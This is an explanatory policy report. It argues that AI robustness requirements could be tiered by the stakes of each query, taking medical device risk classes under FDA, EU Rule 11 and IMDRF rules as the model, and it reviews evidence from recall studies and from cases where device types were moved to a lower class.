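# Matching AI robustness requirements to the stakes of a query, on the model of medical device risk classes

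## What it means to match robustness to stakes

An AI system's robustness is its ability to keep performing acceptably when people reword their requests, send unusual ones, use it in conditions unlike those of its tests, or try to trick it. Medical device regulators require more evidence for devices that could do more harm. A robustness standard for AI could likewise be stricter where a wrong answer could injure someone than where it could not. This is fairly simple to arrange for a product with one job, but harder for a chat assistant, which handles many kinds of requests and whose stakes can change from one message to the next.

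Suppose one person asks an assistant for a limerick about a cat, and another, who has diabetes, enters a blood glucose reading and the carbohydrate content of a meal and asks how many units of insulin to inject. If the limerick doesn't scan, the first person can ask for another. But the second person may inject a wrong dose, and too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours. A single limit on the assistant's failure rate would suit one request badly. One failure in fifty may be tolerable for limericks but is far too many for insulin doses. One in a hundred thousand might suit doses, but the developer would then have to do enough testing to prove that limericks meet the same limit, which would benefit nobody.

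Part of that proof would not make sense for a limerick. A dose should come out the same each time, but a person who asks twice for a limerick probably wants two different ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar allowance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It says that taking the same steps every time is more valuable when somebody must audit the work than in open-ended creative work.

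### What robustness covers

"Robustness" is too broad to test as it stands. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what.

The "of what" in robustness is some aspect of performance, and choosing it means deciding which errors matter. A filter that selects safe videos for children should drop some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alerts. Evaluators therefore need to define acceptable performance before they can measure robustness. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, attributes much of one deployed tool's unsafe default behaviour to how it turned its assessments into action, not simply to a lack of medical knowledge. A single performance score can make such a model look safe or unsafe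 merely because of how the evaluator weighed one error against another.

At least four kinds of robustness matter for a chat assistant. The most ordinary is robustness to rewording. A system that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues tested this on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They wrote five paraphrases of each task and divided a model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. Models differed a good deal, and the newest did modestly better. Oddly, most models handled technical faults such as a tool timeout well, but handled rephrasing less well.

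That ratio measures whether performance drops under paraphrase, so a model that gets half its doses wrong in both the original wording and the paraphrase scores a perfect 1. Because patients need correct answers, a standard tied to harm has to limit failures as well as the drop in performance.

Even an identical question can get different answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero. Rabanser and colleagues call steadiness over repeated runs "consistency" and distinguish it from robustness. A standard for queries has to cover both, since a patient who asks once gets only one of the possible answers. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)²,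 where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so an assistant that always recommends the same wrong dose is perfectly consistent. All 15 models did poorly to modestly on this measure. An evaluator who asks each question once may certify behaviour that does not recur, and *StabilityBench* (2026) also treats inconsistency as a security problem because it undermines the guarantees that people infer from test results.

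Shifted data consists of later cases that differ from the ones a developer tested. Tamponi and colleagues describe a classifier that was trained to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and was then applied to American ones. In a question about insulin, a user might give glucose in millimoles per litre to a system that its developers tested mostly with readings in milligrams per decilitre.

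Hostile input is designed to make the system fail. For a chat assistant, it includes instructions that an attacker hides in a web page the assistant will read. Tamponi and colleagues compare the tuberculosis classifier with one for kidney cancer, which researchers attacked in six ways at three strengths each. Both systems detect disease in images with the same general type of neural network, yet their robustness tests had almost nothing in common. The stakes therefore affect how rare failure must be, but which disturbances to test depends on the setting.

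### Average and worst case

A robustness score can summarise a system's typical or worst performance. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification*, call these average-case and worst-case robustness. They also describe "instance-wise" robustness, which is how robust a system is on a particular case, including the worst one.

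Different measures of robustness can rank the same two assistants differently. In an invented example, assistants A and B each answer 1,000 questions about doses, with every question put in ten wordings, for 10,000 trials each. Both fail 100 trials, so both average 99%. A's failures are on 100 different questions, while B's are all ten wordings of the same ten questions. B therefore gets more questions right in every wording, 990 to A's 900. But A does better if each assistant is judged by its worst question, because A still gets nine of the ten wordings right and B gets none.

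Asking A each question in all ten wordings and taking the majority answer would remove every error. Majority voting across wordings doesn't help B, and a patient who needs one of those ten answers gets a wrong one every time. A requirement of "worst-case robustness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the worst case is taken over wordings, questions, groups of patients or attacks.

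There is some evidence that dangerous errors cluster. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) ranks test questions by the share of 34 models that picked a high-risk answer. When the models had no reference material, the ranking had a long tail of questions on which high-risk failures recurred. Giving the models clean supporting evidence shrank that tail markedly. This pattern resembles B more than A, although the paper counts failures across models rather than across wordings.

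Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

Nobody can try every input to a system that accepts any text, so nobody can find its true worst case. Researchers can sometimes check every variant of an input within a fixed number of character edits. Xian and colleagues object that such variants may look nothing like what people write, and they would rather test the disturbances that developers can expect in use, such as typos, distracting medical details and missing patient information. That seems right for accidental failures, but it is less reassuring against attackers, who have every reason to try what the developer did not expect.

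### Stakes, tiers and proof

The stakes of a query are how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output or the system acted on it. This is narrower than risk, which EU law defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A good reason to sort queries by stakes rather than risk is that a developer could otherwise argue that a very reliable dosing assistant carries little risk, belongs in the same class as a tool that writes limericks, and so need not prove its reliability.

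The stakes of a query depend partly on whether the AI acts on its answer, because a person who reads the answer first may catch a mistake. The same question about an insulin dose can carry different stakes when an assistant suggests the dose than when it sets the pump itself. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

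There is no agreed list of which conversations count as high-stakes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives one working version in its instructions to a model that sorts conversations. It covers decisions or advice that could significantly affect health, physical safety or survival, along with legal status, substantial financial loss, security threats and irreversible outcomes. The insulin question falls under health, while the limerick fits none of these categories.

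A tier is a category of uses or queries that must all meet the same requirement. Part of the requirement concerns performance. It might set a failure limit, which is the highest share of queries in the tier on which the system may fail. The other part is the evidentiary burden, which is the amount and kind of proof a developer must supply before and after release. A system might meet a strict limit even if its developer can't prove it. Many developers currently supply little proof. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 large biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for about 32% of them, and only a very limited one for about another 32%. The most common evidence was steady performance across several datasets, which they consider a convenient proxy rather than a guarantee, because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown.

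Device regulators decide how much proof to require by starting from a product's intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law), which is what the maker says the product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue, though a label may narrow that to making incisions in the cornea. The intended use and the risk to the patient or user largely determine which of three classes a device belongs to, and the class determines what the maker must submit before selling it. A maker can't entirely control the intended use through careful wording, because the federal rule, the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), says the term refers to the objective intent of those responsible for the label. Evidence of that intent can include advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

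### Tiers by domain and tiers by query

There are two ways to apply this principle to AI. With domain tiers, a product meets the standard of its field, so a health product meets a health standard in everything it does. With query tiers, one assistant meets different standards for different messages.

The EU's AI Act enacts a form of domain tiers. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four: prohibited uses, high-risk uses, uses that carry transparency duties, and a large remainder with no mandatory requirements under the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that only high-risk systems have to meet the Act's robustness requirement. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness, but Tamponi and colleagues complain that it contains no metrics or thresholds.

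A regulator can assign domain tiers before release, largely from documents. But these tiers classify queries poorly. A limerick from a diabetes app comes under the health standard, while an insulin question to a general assistant may come under no robustness standard at all. Query tiers would, in principle, classify both correctly. However, some component has to detect the insulin question while the system runs, and any dose question it misses is treated as low-stakes.

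A whole system's tier can depend on how it handles one kind of query. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover AI that influences elections, among other uses. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft exempts general-purpose systems from that category if they have sufficient safeguards against such use, for example if a chatbot clearly declines these requests.

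### Where the analogy strains

A scalpel is used to cut tissue, but a general-purpose AI system, which its provider offers for many tasks, has no comparable declared use to classify. Ong and colleagues observe that regulators developed their current approaches for AI models built to produce specific healthcare decisions, whereas people often use language models for tasks they weren't designed for. MedTech Dive reported in its coverage of generative AI devices that open-ended input makes the boundaries of a device's intended use harder to know.

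Xian and colleagues drafted a test plan for an imaginary pharmacy chatbot that handles non-prescription medicines. Its nine scenarios include conversations of up to 12 turns, adverse drug interactions, partly missing patient information, typos, and requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot should refuse. A tester could work through that list, but no one could write the equivalent for an assistant that also does tax returns, poems and computer code. If that assistant refused everything not on a list, it would no longer serve its purpose as a general assistant.

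It is also unclear when such an assistant is a medical device. Ong and colleagues give the example of tools that transcribe and summarise patient visits, which companies sell without device approval even though the summaries may influence the next clinician's decisions. Under the US rule on intended use, a maker's knowledge of a use can count as evidence of intent even if the maker never advertised that use. Developers of chat assistants almost certainly know that people ask about medicines, but it is unsettled whether that is enough to bring an assistant under device law.

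None of this rules out the idea, which gains support if Tamponi and colleagues are right that robustness depends on how a system is used and is not a fixed property of the system. An assistant with many uses would then have no single level of robustness to certify, so some division into tiers would be necessary even without the example of medical devices. The device model adds a way to decide how much proof to require for each tier.

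### What is law today

US device classification is settled law, but it does not specifically address chat assistants. The EU's robustness requirement is also law, but developers do not have to meet it yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

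Other pieces are still proposals. The Commission's classification guidelines are a draft. The European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is under development, according to AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency. In the United States, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper from August 2026, not draft or final guidance.

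Robustness tiers for individual queries are a thought experiment that no regulator has adopted. The failure rates given above for limericks and doses are only illustrative.

To turn the thought experiment into a standard, someone would have to assign the insulin question to a tier and be able to justify that choice to a developer who disagrees. The tier would need a failure limit, and the developer would need a way to show, with a finite number of tests, that the assistant stays under it. Once in use, the assistant would have to recognize the dose question among requests for limericks and handle it with more care. The rules would also have to work when developers describe a health product as entertainment, or when users try to get around the safeguards by asking for the dose as part of a story.

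## How device regulators match evidence to harm

Regulators in the United States and the European Union assign medical devices to risk classes in different ways. The FDA keeps a list of device types and gives each type a class, while the EU publishes rules that makers use to classify their own products. The two methods can put the same software in different classes, as they do with a program that looks for strokes on brain scans.

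### The US classes and routes

Congress extended the FDA's authority to devices in 1976. The agency groups products into generic types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and all products of one type share a class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), an economic study of the system, tracks about 5,000 of these types.

According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, Class I devices pose low to moderate risk and are subject only to general controls, which are baseline duties such as registering with the agency, labelling products truthfully and reporting injuries. Class II devices pose moderate to high risk and are also subject to special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. These may include a performance standard, a specific test or a warning on the label. Class III devices pose high risk and need premarket approval as well as general controls.

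Most Class I products go on sale without any submission to the FDA. A Class II product usually needs a 510(k) submission, as does a Class I product without an exemption. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which may itself have been cleared through the same kind of comparison.

If a new kind of device has low to moderate risk and there is no existing product to compare it with, the maker can file a De Novo request. RAPath's *How Classification Works* explains that this creates a new device type with its own class and special controls, and later makers can then file a 510(k) comparing their devices with the first one. In Class III, the maker has to prove with valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, even if similar devices are already on the market.

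The evidence required rises steeply between these routes. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Classification*, a trade guide, says that makers rarely need clinical data in Class I, sometimes need it in Class II and almost always need it in Class III. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, in which the average cost was $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for premarket approval. Those figures are old and self-reported, but a threefold difference is large enough to affect which products firms try to develop.

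MedDeviceGuide puts about 47% of device types in Class I, 43% in Class II and 10% in Class III. A type may contain one product or hundreds, so the shares of products may differ. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all AI products reached the US market through 510(k), a route that is less demanding than the strictest one and does not require prospective testing on people.

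The FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* says that a device's US class reflects both its risks and the controls needed for reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. A dangerous but well-understood device can therefore belong in Class II, if the FDA knows which special controls will keep it safe.

### The EU classes

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. MDCG (2021), guidance from a committee of national regulators, says this classification takes into account a device's intended purpose and inherent risks. The maker works out the class itself and must justify it in the device's technical documentation.

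Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker of an ordinary Class I device certifies it by compiling the documentation and declaring that the device meets the law, and can then sell it. If a Class I device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, an outside body must check that aspect of it. From Class IIa upwards, every maker needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to audit makers and review their evidence. This review becomes more thorough as the class rises.

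In the EU, makers of devices in every class must evaluate clinical evidence, but in the lower classes they can often rely on existing data. For Class III devices and implants, the regulation normally requires a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people), with some exceptions. Duties after release also increase with class. Makers of Class IIb and III devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of Class IIa devices at least every two years. Makers of Class I devices update a simpler report when necessary.

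### Why Rule 11 leaves little software in Class I

Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is also Class IIa, unless it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger, which makes it IIb. All other software is Class I.

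Very little software falls into that last category. The European Commission's guidance on the rule, first issued in 2019, says that all medical device software characteristically provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. Software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, and that purpose usually places it in class IIa or above.

This was a big change, because most stand-alone software had been in Class I under the previous rules, according to the law firm Sidley (2019). The consultancy Johner Institute reports that an app that helps choose and calculate doses of cancer drugs moved from Class I to Class III, software that suggests diagnoses from test results moved from I to at least IIb, and an app that diagnoses sleep apnoea moved from I to at least IIa. The makers of such apps could no longer self-certify them.

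The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised version of the guidance in June 2025. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* says that the revision did not change the structure of Rule 11, and that Class I is a small residual category in practice. The 2019 version gives one example of Class I software, an app that estimates fertile days for people trying to conceive. A working draft of the revision, which the trade association Pharma Deutschland published, adds an app that turns symbols into speech for people with difficulty communicating. The draft also lists software that recommends insulin doses to a patient as medical device software, whether the patient uses a pump, a pen or a syringe. Because a wrong dose can kill, an insulin app would almost certainly be classed above IIa.

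COCIR (2017), a trade association for medical imaging and health technology firms, objected early on that Rule 11 classifies products by the severity of harm and not its probability, so a product's class may not match its actual risk. That description is fair, since Rule 11 classifies by what this report calls stakes. Even high reliability therefore doesn't lower a product's class, though the maker can still use that reliability to satisfy the requirements of the class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the device regulation and rewrite Rule 11.

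### The IMDRF matrix

Rule 11 takes its logic from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. The framework in IMDRF (2014) sorts software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the information the software provides.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm. A serious condition progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, and the user normally has time to notice a bad recommendation. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

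Information from software is most significant when it is used to treat or diagnose, meaning that someone will act on it immediately or soon, or that it controls another device. Software drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, as triage software does. It informs clinical management if its output will not trigger any action in the near term.

The table gives the IMDRF category for each combination, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The EU class in brackets comes from the Commission's guidance, which offers the conversion as an illustration only.

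| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (Class III) | III (Class IIb) | II (Class IIa) |
| Serious | III (Class IIb) | II (Class IIa) | I (Class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (Class IIa) | I (Class IIa) | I (Class IIa) |

In the critical row, Category IV includes software that distinguishes a bleeding stroke from a blocked artery so that doctors can choose a treatment. Software that plans radiation treatment for a particular tumour is in Category III because it drives management. Under the Commission's guidance, Category II includes a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor, because the program only informs the decision.

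For serious conditions, an app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in Category III because it treats the condition. A cognitive therapy program is in Category II if a specialist uses its results to choose the therapy. Software that only informs decisions about a serious condition is in Category I. For non-serious conditions, software that treats or diagnoses is in Category II, and everything else is in Category I.

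The EU conversion loses much of this detail. Six of the nine cells fall in Class IIa and none in Class I, so a program that offers background information on a minor complaint is in the same class as one that drives the treatment of a serious illness.

The cognitive therapy program also shows how much a device's autonomy can affect its class. For the same disease and patient, the Commission's guidance puts the program in Class IIa when a specialist decides on the therapy, but two steps higher, in Class III, when the software adjusts the therapy based on its own diagnosis. The Class III rating comes from a separate rule on devices that combine diagnosis with treatment.

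Two further provisions of the 2014 framework would cause problems for a general-purpose assistant. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, the framework treats the condition as critical. If a maker says that its software works across several conditions, the software takes the highest category that applies to any of them. The EU regulation similarly applies the strictest relevant rule. Read literally, these provisions would push an assistant that discusses every illness with the public towards the top category, and its answers about hay fever would have to meet the same standard as its answers about strokes.

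### What the 2025 document changed

In January 2025, the IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which supplements the matrix and extends the analysis to software inside hardware devices. It lists many features for makers to describe, including who will use the software, where its inputs come from, whether users can follow its reasoning and whether it can update itself after release.

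N81 separates four degrees of autonomy. An independent system acts on its output without human intervention. A conditionally independent system involves a person only in some cases. A supervised system acts by itself but lets a person step in. A non-autonomous system gives its output to a person, who then decides.

N81's main worked example shows why the middle degrees need attention. The software searches health records for adults who may have prediabetes and sends those above a threshold to a clinician. If it flags a healthy person, the clinician can correct the mistake. But the clinician isn't told about people below the threshold, so can't catch the cases the software misses. N81 still rates the overall risk as fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same arrangement would be much more dangerous for an illness that kills within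 hours.

N81 also says that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests assuming that the software does fail, by setting that probability to 1, and then estimating the chance of harm from other factors where possible. For an insulin app, a maker would assume a wrong dose and ask whether the patient would notice it before injecting. This partly answers COCIR's complaint, because probability can still count, but it is estimated from the circumstances of use rather than from a maker's claims about its software's reliability. For the same reason, N81 calls for makers to categorise software before they consider safeguards.

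The document says that rigid categories may not always be possible or useful. It offers no new ones and leaves classification to each jurisdiction, but says makers should assess each function of a multi-function product separately. That would suit a general-purpose assistant better than the highest-category provision from 2014, because answering dose questions and writing limericks could count as separate functions.

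IEC 62304, an older international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, divides software in roughly this way, using three safety classes. Software is in Class A if its failure cannot injure anyone, in Class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and in Class C if it could cause serious injury or death. The class determines what engineering work is required. All three classes require basic planning and a statement of what the software must do. Class B adds, among other things, a documented architecture and tests of how the parts work together, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

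IEC 62304 also assumes that the software will fail, but it takes into account safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how much insulin a pump can deliver. N81 would ignore such a limit when categorising software.

The standard lets a maker put different parts of a program in different classes if the maker can show that a failure in one part will not spread to another. Developers of conventional software can sometimes do this by running the parts on separate processors. The developer of a chat assistant would probably struggle to do so, because one neural network answers both the dose question and the request for a limerick.

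### One stroke product in two systems

Suppose a company makes software that examines CT scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. In the EU, its risk class depends on what the company says the alert is for. If the software is meant to diagnose strokes so that doctors can choose a treatment, the Commission's guidance puts it in Class III. The company would then need an assessment by a notified body, normally a clinical investigation, and a safety report at least once a year.

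The company might instead say that the software only moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and that a doctor will read every scan anyway. The 2014 framework lists triage under driving clinical management, which is Category III for a critical condition and corresponds to Class IIb in the conversion table. But the test in Rule 11 is whether a decision based on the software could cause death. If a specialist reaches a stroke patient an hour late, the delay might well be fatal, so a cautious notified body could insist on Class III.

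In February 2018, the FDA accepted Viz.AI's software, which checked CT scans for a suspected blocked artery and notified a specialist. Nothing equivalent was on the market, so the company used the De Novo route, and the FDA created a Class II type for triage and notification software. Later makers could file a 510(k) and compare their products with one the agency had already accepted.

Both systems account for the fact that a stroke can kill, but Rule 11 bases the class directly on the severity of the possible harm, while the FDA asks which controls would make the product acceptably safe. The FDA decided that special controls were enough for software that alerts a doctor who still reads the scan. Whether they are enough depends on how hospitals use the software. If radiologists come to rely on the alerts and leave unflagged scans until the next morning, the software's misses become as dangerous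 as the prediabetes program's would be for an urgent disease. Under IEC 62304, the company would probably have to treat its software as Class C unless it could show that the doctor's own reading reduced the danger enough.

### Recalls of AI devices

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the proof regulators ask for is related to how products later perform. In November 2024 they searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. They also used the FDA's public summaries to record whether each maker had reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data or a prospective trial.

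Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had at least one recall. These devices had 182 recalls in total, of which 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 concerned delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. These early recalls suggest that at least some of the faults could have been found before release.

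The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. These devices also averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on existing data and 2.0 for devices with a prospective trial. On this rough measure, prospective trials were associated with no fewer recalls than tests on existing data, though they are more expensive.

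The type of company mattered even more. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Or public companies may sell more units, so more users could find a fault. The analysis did not adjust for sales, and some devices with no recalls may have had few users. A recall also shows only that somebody found a problem, not necessarily that a patient was harmed.

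Lee and colleagues mention other limits. They relied on public summaries, which may have left out studies that makers had done. They could not count software updates that fixed a fault without an official recall, and they had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

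*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) examined 903 devices and likewise found that recalls were more likely where information on the supporting clinical studies was missing. Incorrect use of a device was also associated with a recall hazard about 3.3 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.97 to 10.71 includes both almost no effect and a very large one.

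Neither study tests whether the classes themselves are right. Nearly all the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample came through 510(k), so the study compares makers who faced similar legal requirements but offered different amounts of evidence. The results suggest that 510(k) lets through products without evidence that they work on patients' data, and that those products cause more trouble later. Similarly, putting an AI system in the right tier achieves little if the developer can meet the tier's requirements without testing whether the system works in real use.

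### What happened when devices moved down a class

The FDA sometimes moves a whole device type to a lower class, and Rogers uses these moves to study the effects of classification. He looks at 12 device types, including soft contact lenses, that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He also looks at a larger group, including ventilator tubing, that it moved from Class II to Class I, with 56 types in the main analysis.

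Rogers measures the change in the device types that moved and subtracts the change over the same years in similar types that did not, because products change over time for many reasons. If serious injuries fell by five a year in the first group and by two in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of three a year. In his preferred version, he compares each moved type with the two never-moved types that had the most similar records over the previous five years. He repeats the analysis using two other comparison groups, types that treat similar ailments and types that the FDA moved later. The data include about 1.2 million patents and the FDA's database of 9.7 million reports of device problems.

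Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patent filings and device submissions by 140% to 315%. The number of firms submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, although from a base of only one firm every ten years per device type. The least experienced firms increased their submissions most. The cost of premarket approval seems to have kept products off the market, presumably including some that would have helped patients.

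The safety result for this move is less clear. Rogers finds no statistically significant increase in serious events, but his preferred estimate suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. With only 12 device types, the study could easily miss a real increase. Fiedler described the results on harm in an earlier version of the paper as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy (*Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*).

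More surprisingly, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% after devices moved from Class II to Class I, relative to what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths may have fallen by 40% to 70%, though these device types had averaged only 0.2 deaths a year before the move. The price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Most of these results use raw counts of events, which could fall just because people used the devices less. For the 15 types that Rogers could link to insurance claims, he divided the events by the number of procedures and found a similar decline.

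Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. In the 1990s, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that it had complied with the FDA's requirements. A company whose device moved to Class I lost that defence, so it had more to fear from being sued. Safety improved more at large companies, which have assets that an injured patient can claim, than at small ones, which can go bankrupt instead. As this explanation predicts, Rogers found no improvement in safety among a group of devices that moved in 2015, when the defence was already gone. The companies that lost the defence faced greater liability as well as weaker requirements, so the study does not show that weaker requirements alone make products safer.

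The choice of devices also limits the result. The FDA selected types for the second kind of move partly because they had few reported problems, and most were familiar products. Rogers finds that older types fared better after a move. He estimates from the trend that a move stops making safety worse once a type has been around for about 30 years in Class III or 63 years in Class II. Those ages are rough, and when he repeats the calculation with counts of serious events, the effect of age is only marginally significant for the first kind of move and not significant for the second.

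Even so, the study gives regulators a reason to lower a product's class once they understand how it fails. The failures of chat assistants are far from well understood, because developers replace the underlying models every few months and each new model may fail in new ways. The stakes of an insulin question stay the same, so an AI standard that followed Rogers's reasoning would keep the question in a high tier and require less proof only as evidence about the assistant's failures accumulated.

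## Assigning an AI use or query to a tier

Almost anyone would put the insulin question in a high tier and the limerick in a low one. A standard needs a method that gives those results and sensible ones for requests nobody has anticipated. The FDA has outlined such a method for medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 places each function of a device on two axes, one for what it does and one for how much harm a wrong output could cause.

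The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA does not use it to tell companies what evidence to submit, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. The law firm briefing Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Patients, healthcare providers and device firms sent in hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

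### The FDA's two axes

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four levels of the activity axis, using the FDA's examples. At the lowest level, software gives information, such as a score for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event, without directing anyone to act. At the second level, it directs action, for instance by strongly urging someone to seek emergency care. At the third level, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts with full autonomy. "Acting" here includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of treatment orders in a hospital.

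The consequences axis measures, from limited to severe, the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. In the FDA's example, autonomous software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomous software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding, while a needless course of antibiotics usually does much less damage.

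Three more of the agency's examples appear in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting dose that controls blood sugar between meals. The software only provides information in all three cases, so a scheme based on autonomy alone would not distinguish them.

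*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, activity stands in for probability, because more autonomy leaves fewer chances for a person to catch an error. The estimate then depends on the circumstances of use rather than a developer's claims about reliability, as in the IMDRF's 2025 document.

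The framework ranks functions but does not yet sort them into tiers. It is a gradient with no marked boundaries, unlike the IMDRF matrix, which has nine labelled cells. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each region would require or how the regions correspond to Classes I, II and III. The axes also don't determine whether a function is a medical device.

### How information becomes direction

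The boundary between the first two levels of activity is blurred. The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). An answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more focused on an action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes asks a chat assistant what basal insulin does, and gets a textbook explanation. He asks why morning readings run high, and the assistant lists common causes. He then says his own have been around 190 mg/dL all week on 20 units, and asks what people usually do. If the assistant replies that people with readings like his often go up to 22 units, it has in effect given him a dose. His last question would look like a request for general information to anyone who had not read the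 earlier messages.

Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering whether to assess conversational devices over realistic conversations, which would catch this kind of drift. Query tiers would need something similar, because "What do people usually do?" is harmless after a question about wedding presents but dangerous after one about insulin. The tier should therefore depend on the latest message and any earlier messages that give it its meaning.

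The tier may also depend on who reads the answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's reasoning that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable. If an assistant tells the man above to take 60 units, a diabetes specialist would notice that this triples his dose, but a newly diagnosed patient may not know what a normal change looks like. The FDA raises a similar question about general doctors who use software outside their specialty.

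Some outputs are hard for anybody to check. A doctor usually can't tell that a laboratory value is wrong by looking at it, so the FDA is considering placing diagnostic tests, measurements and signal processing higher on the consequences axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act. Being unable to check an answer makes harm more likely rather than more severe, so this adjustment might fit better on the activity axis. The choice of axis matters little for assigning a tier, as long as nobody counts the same weakness on both.

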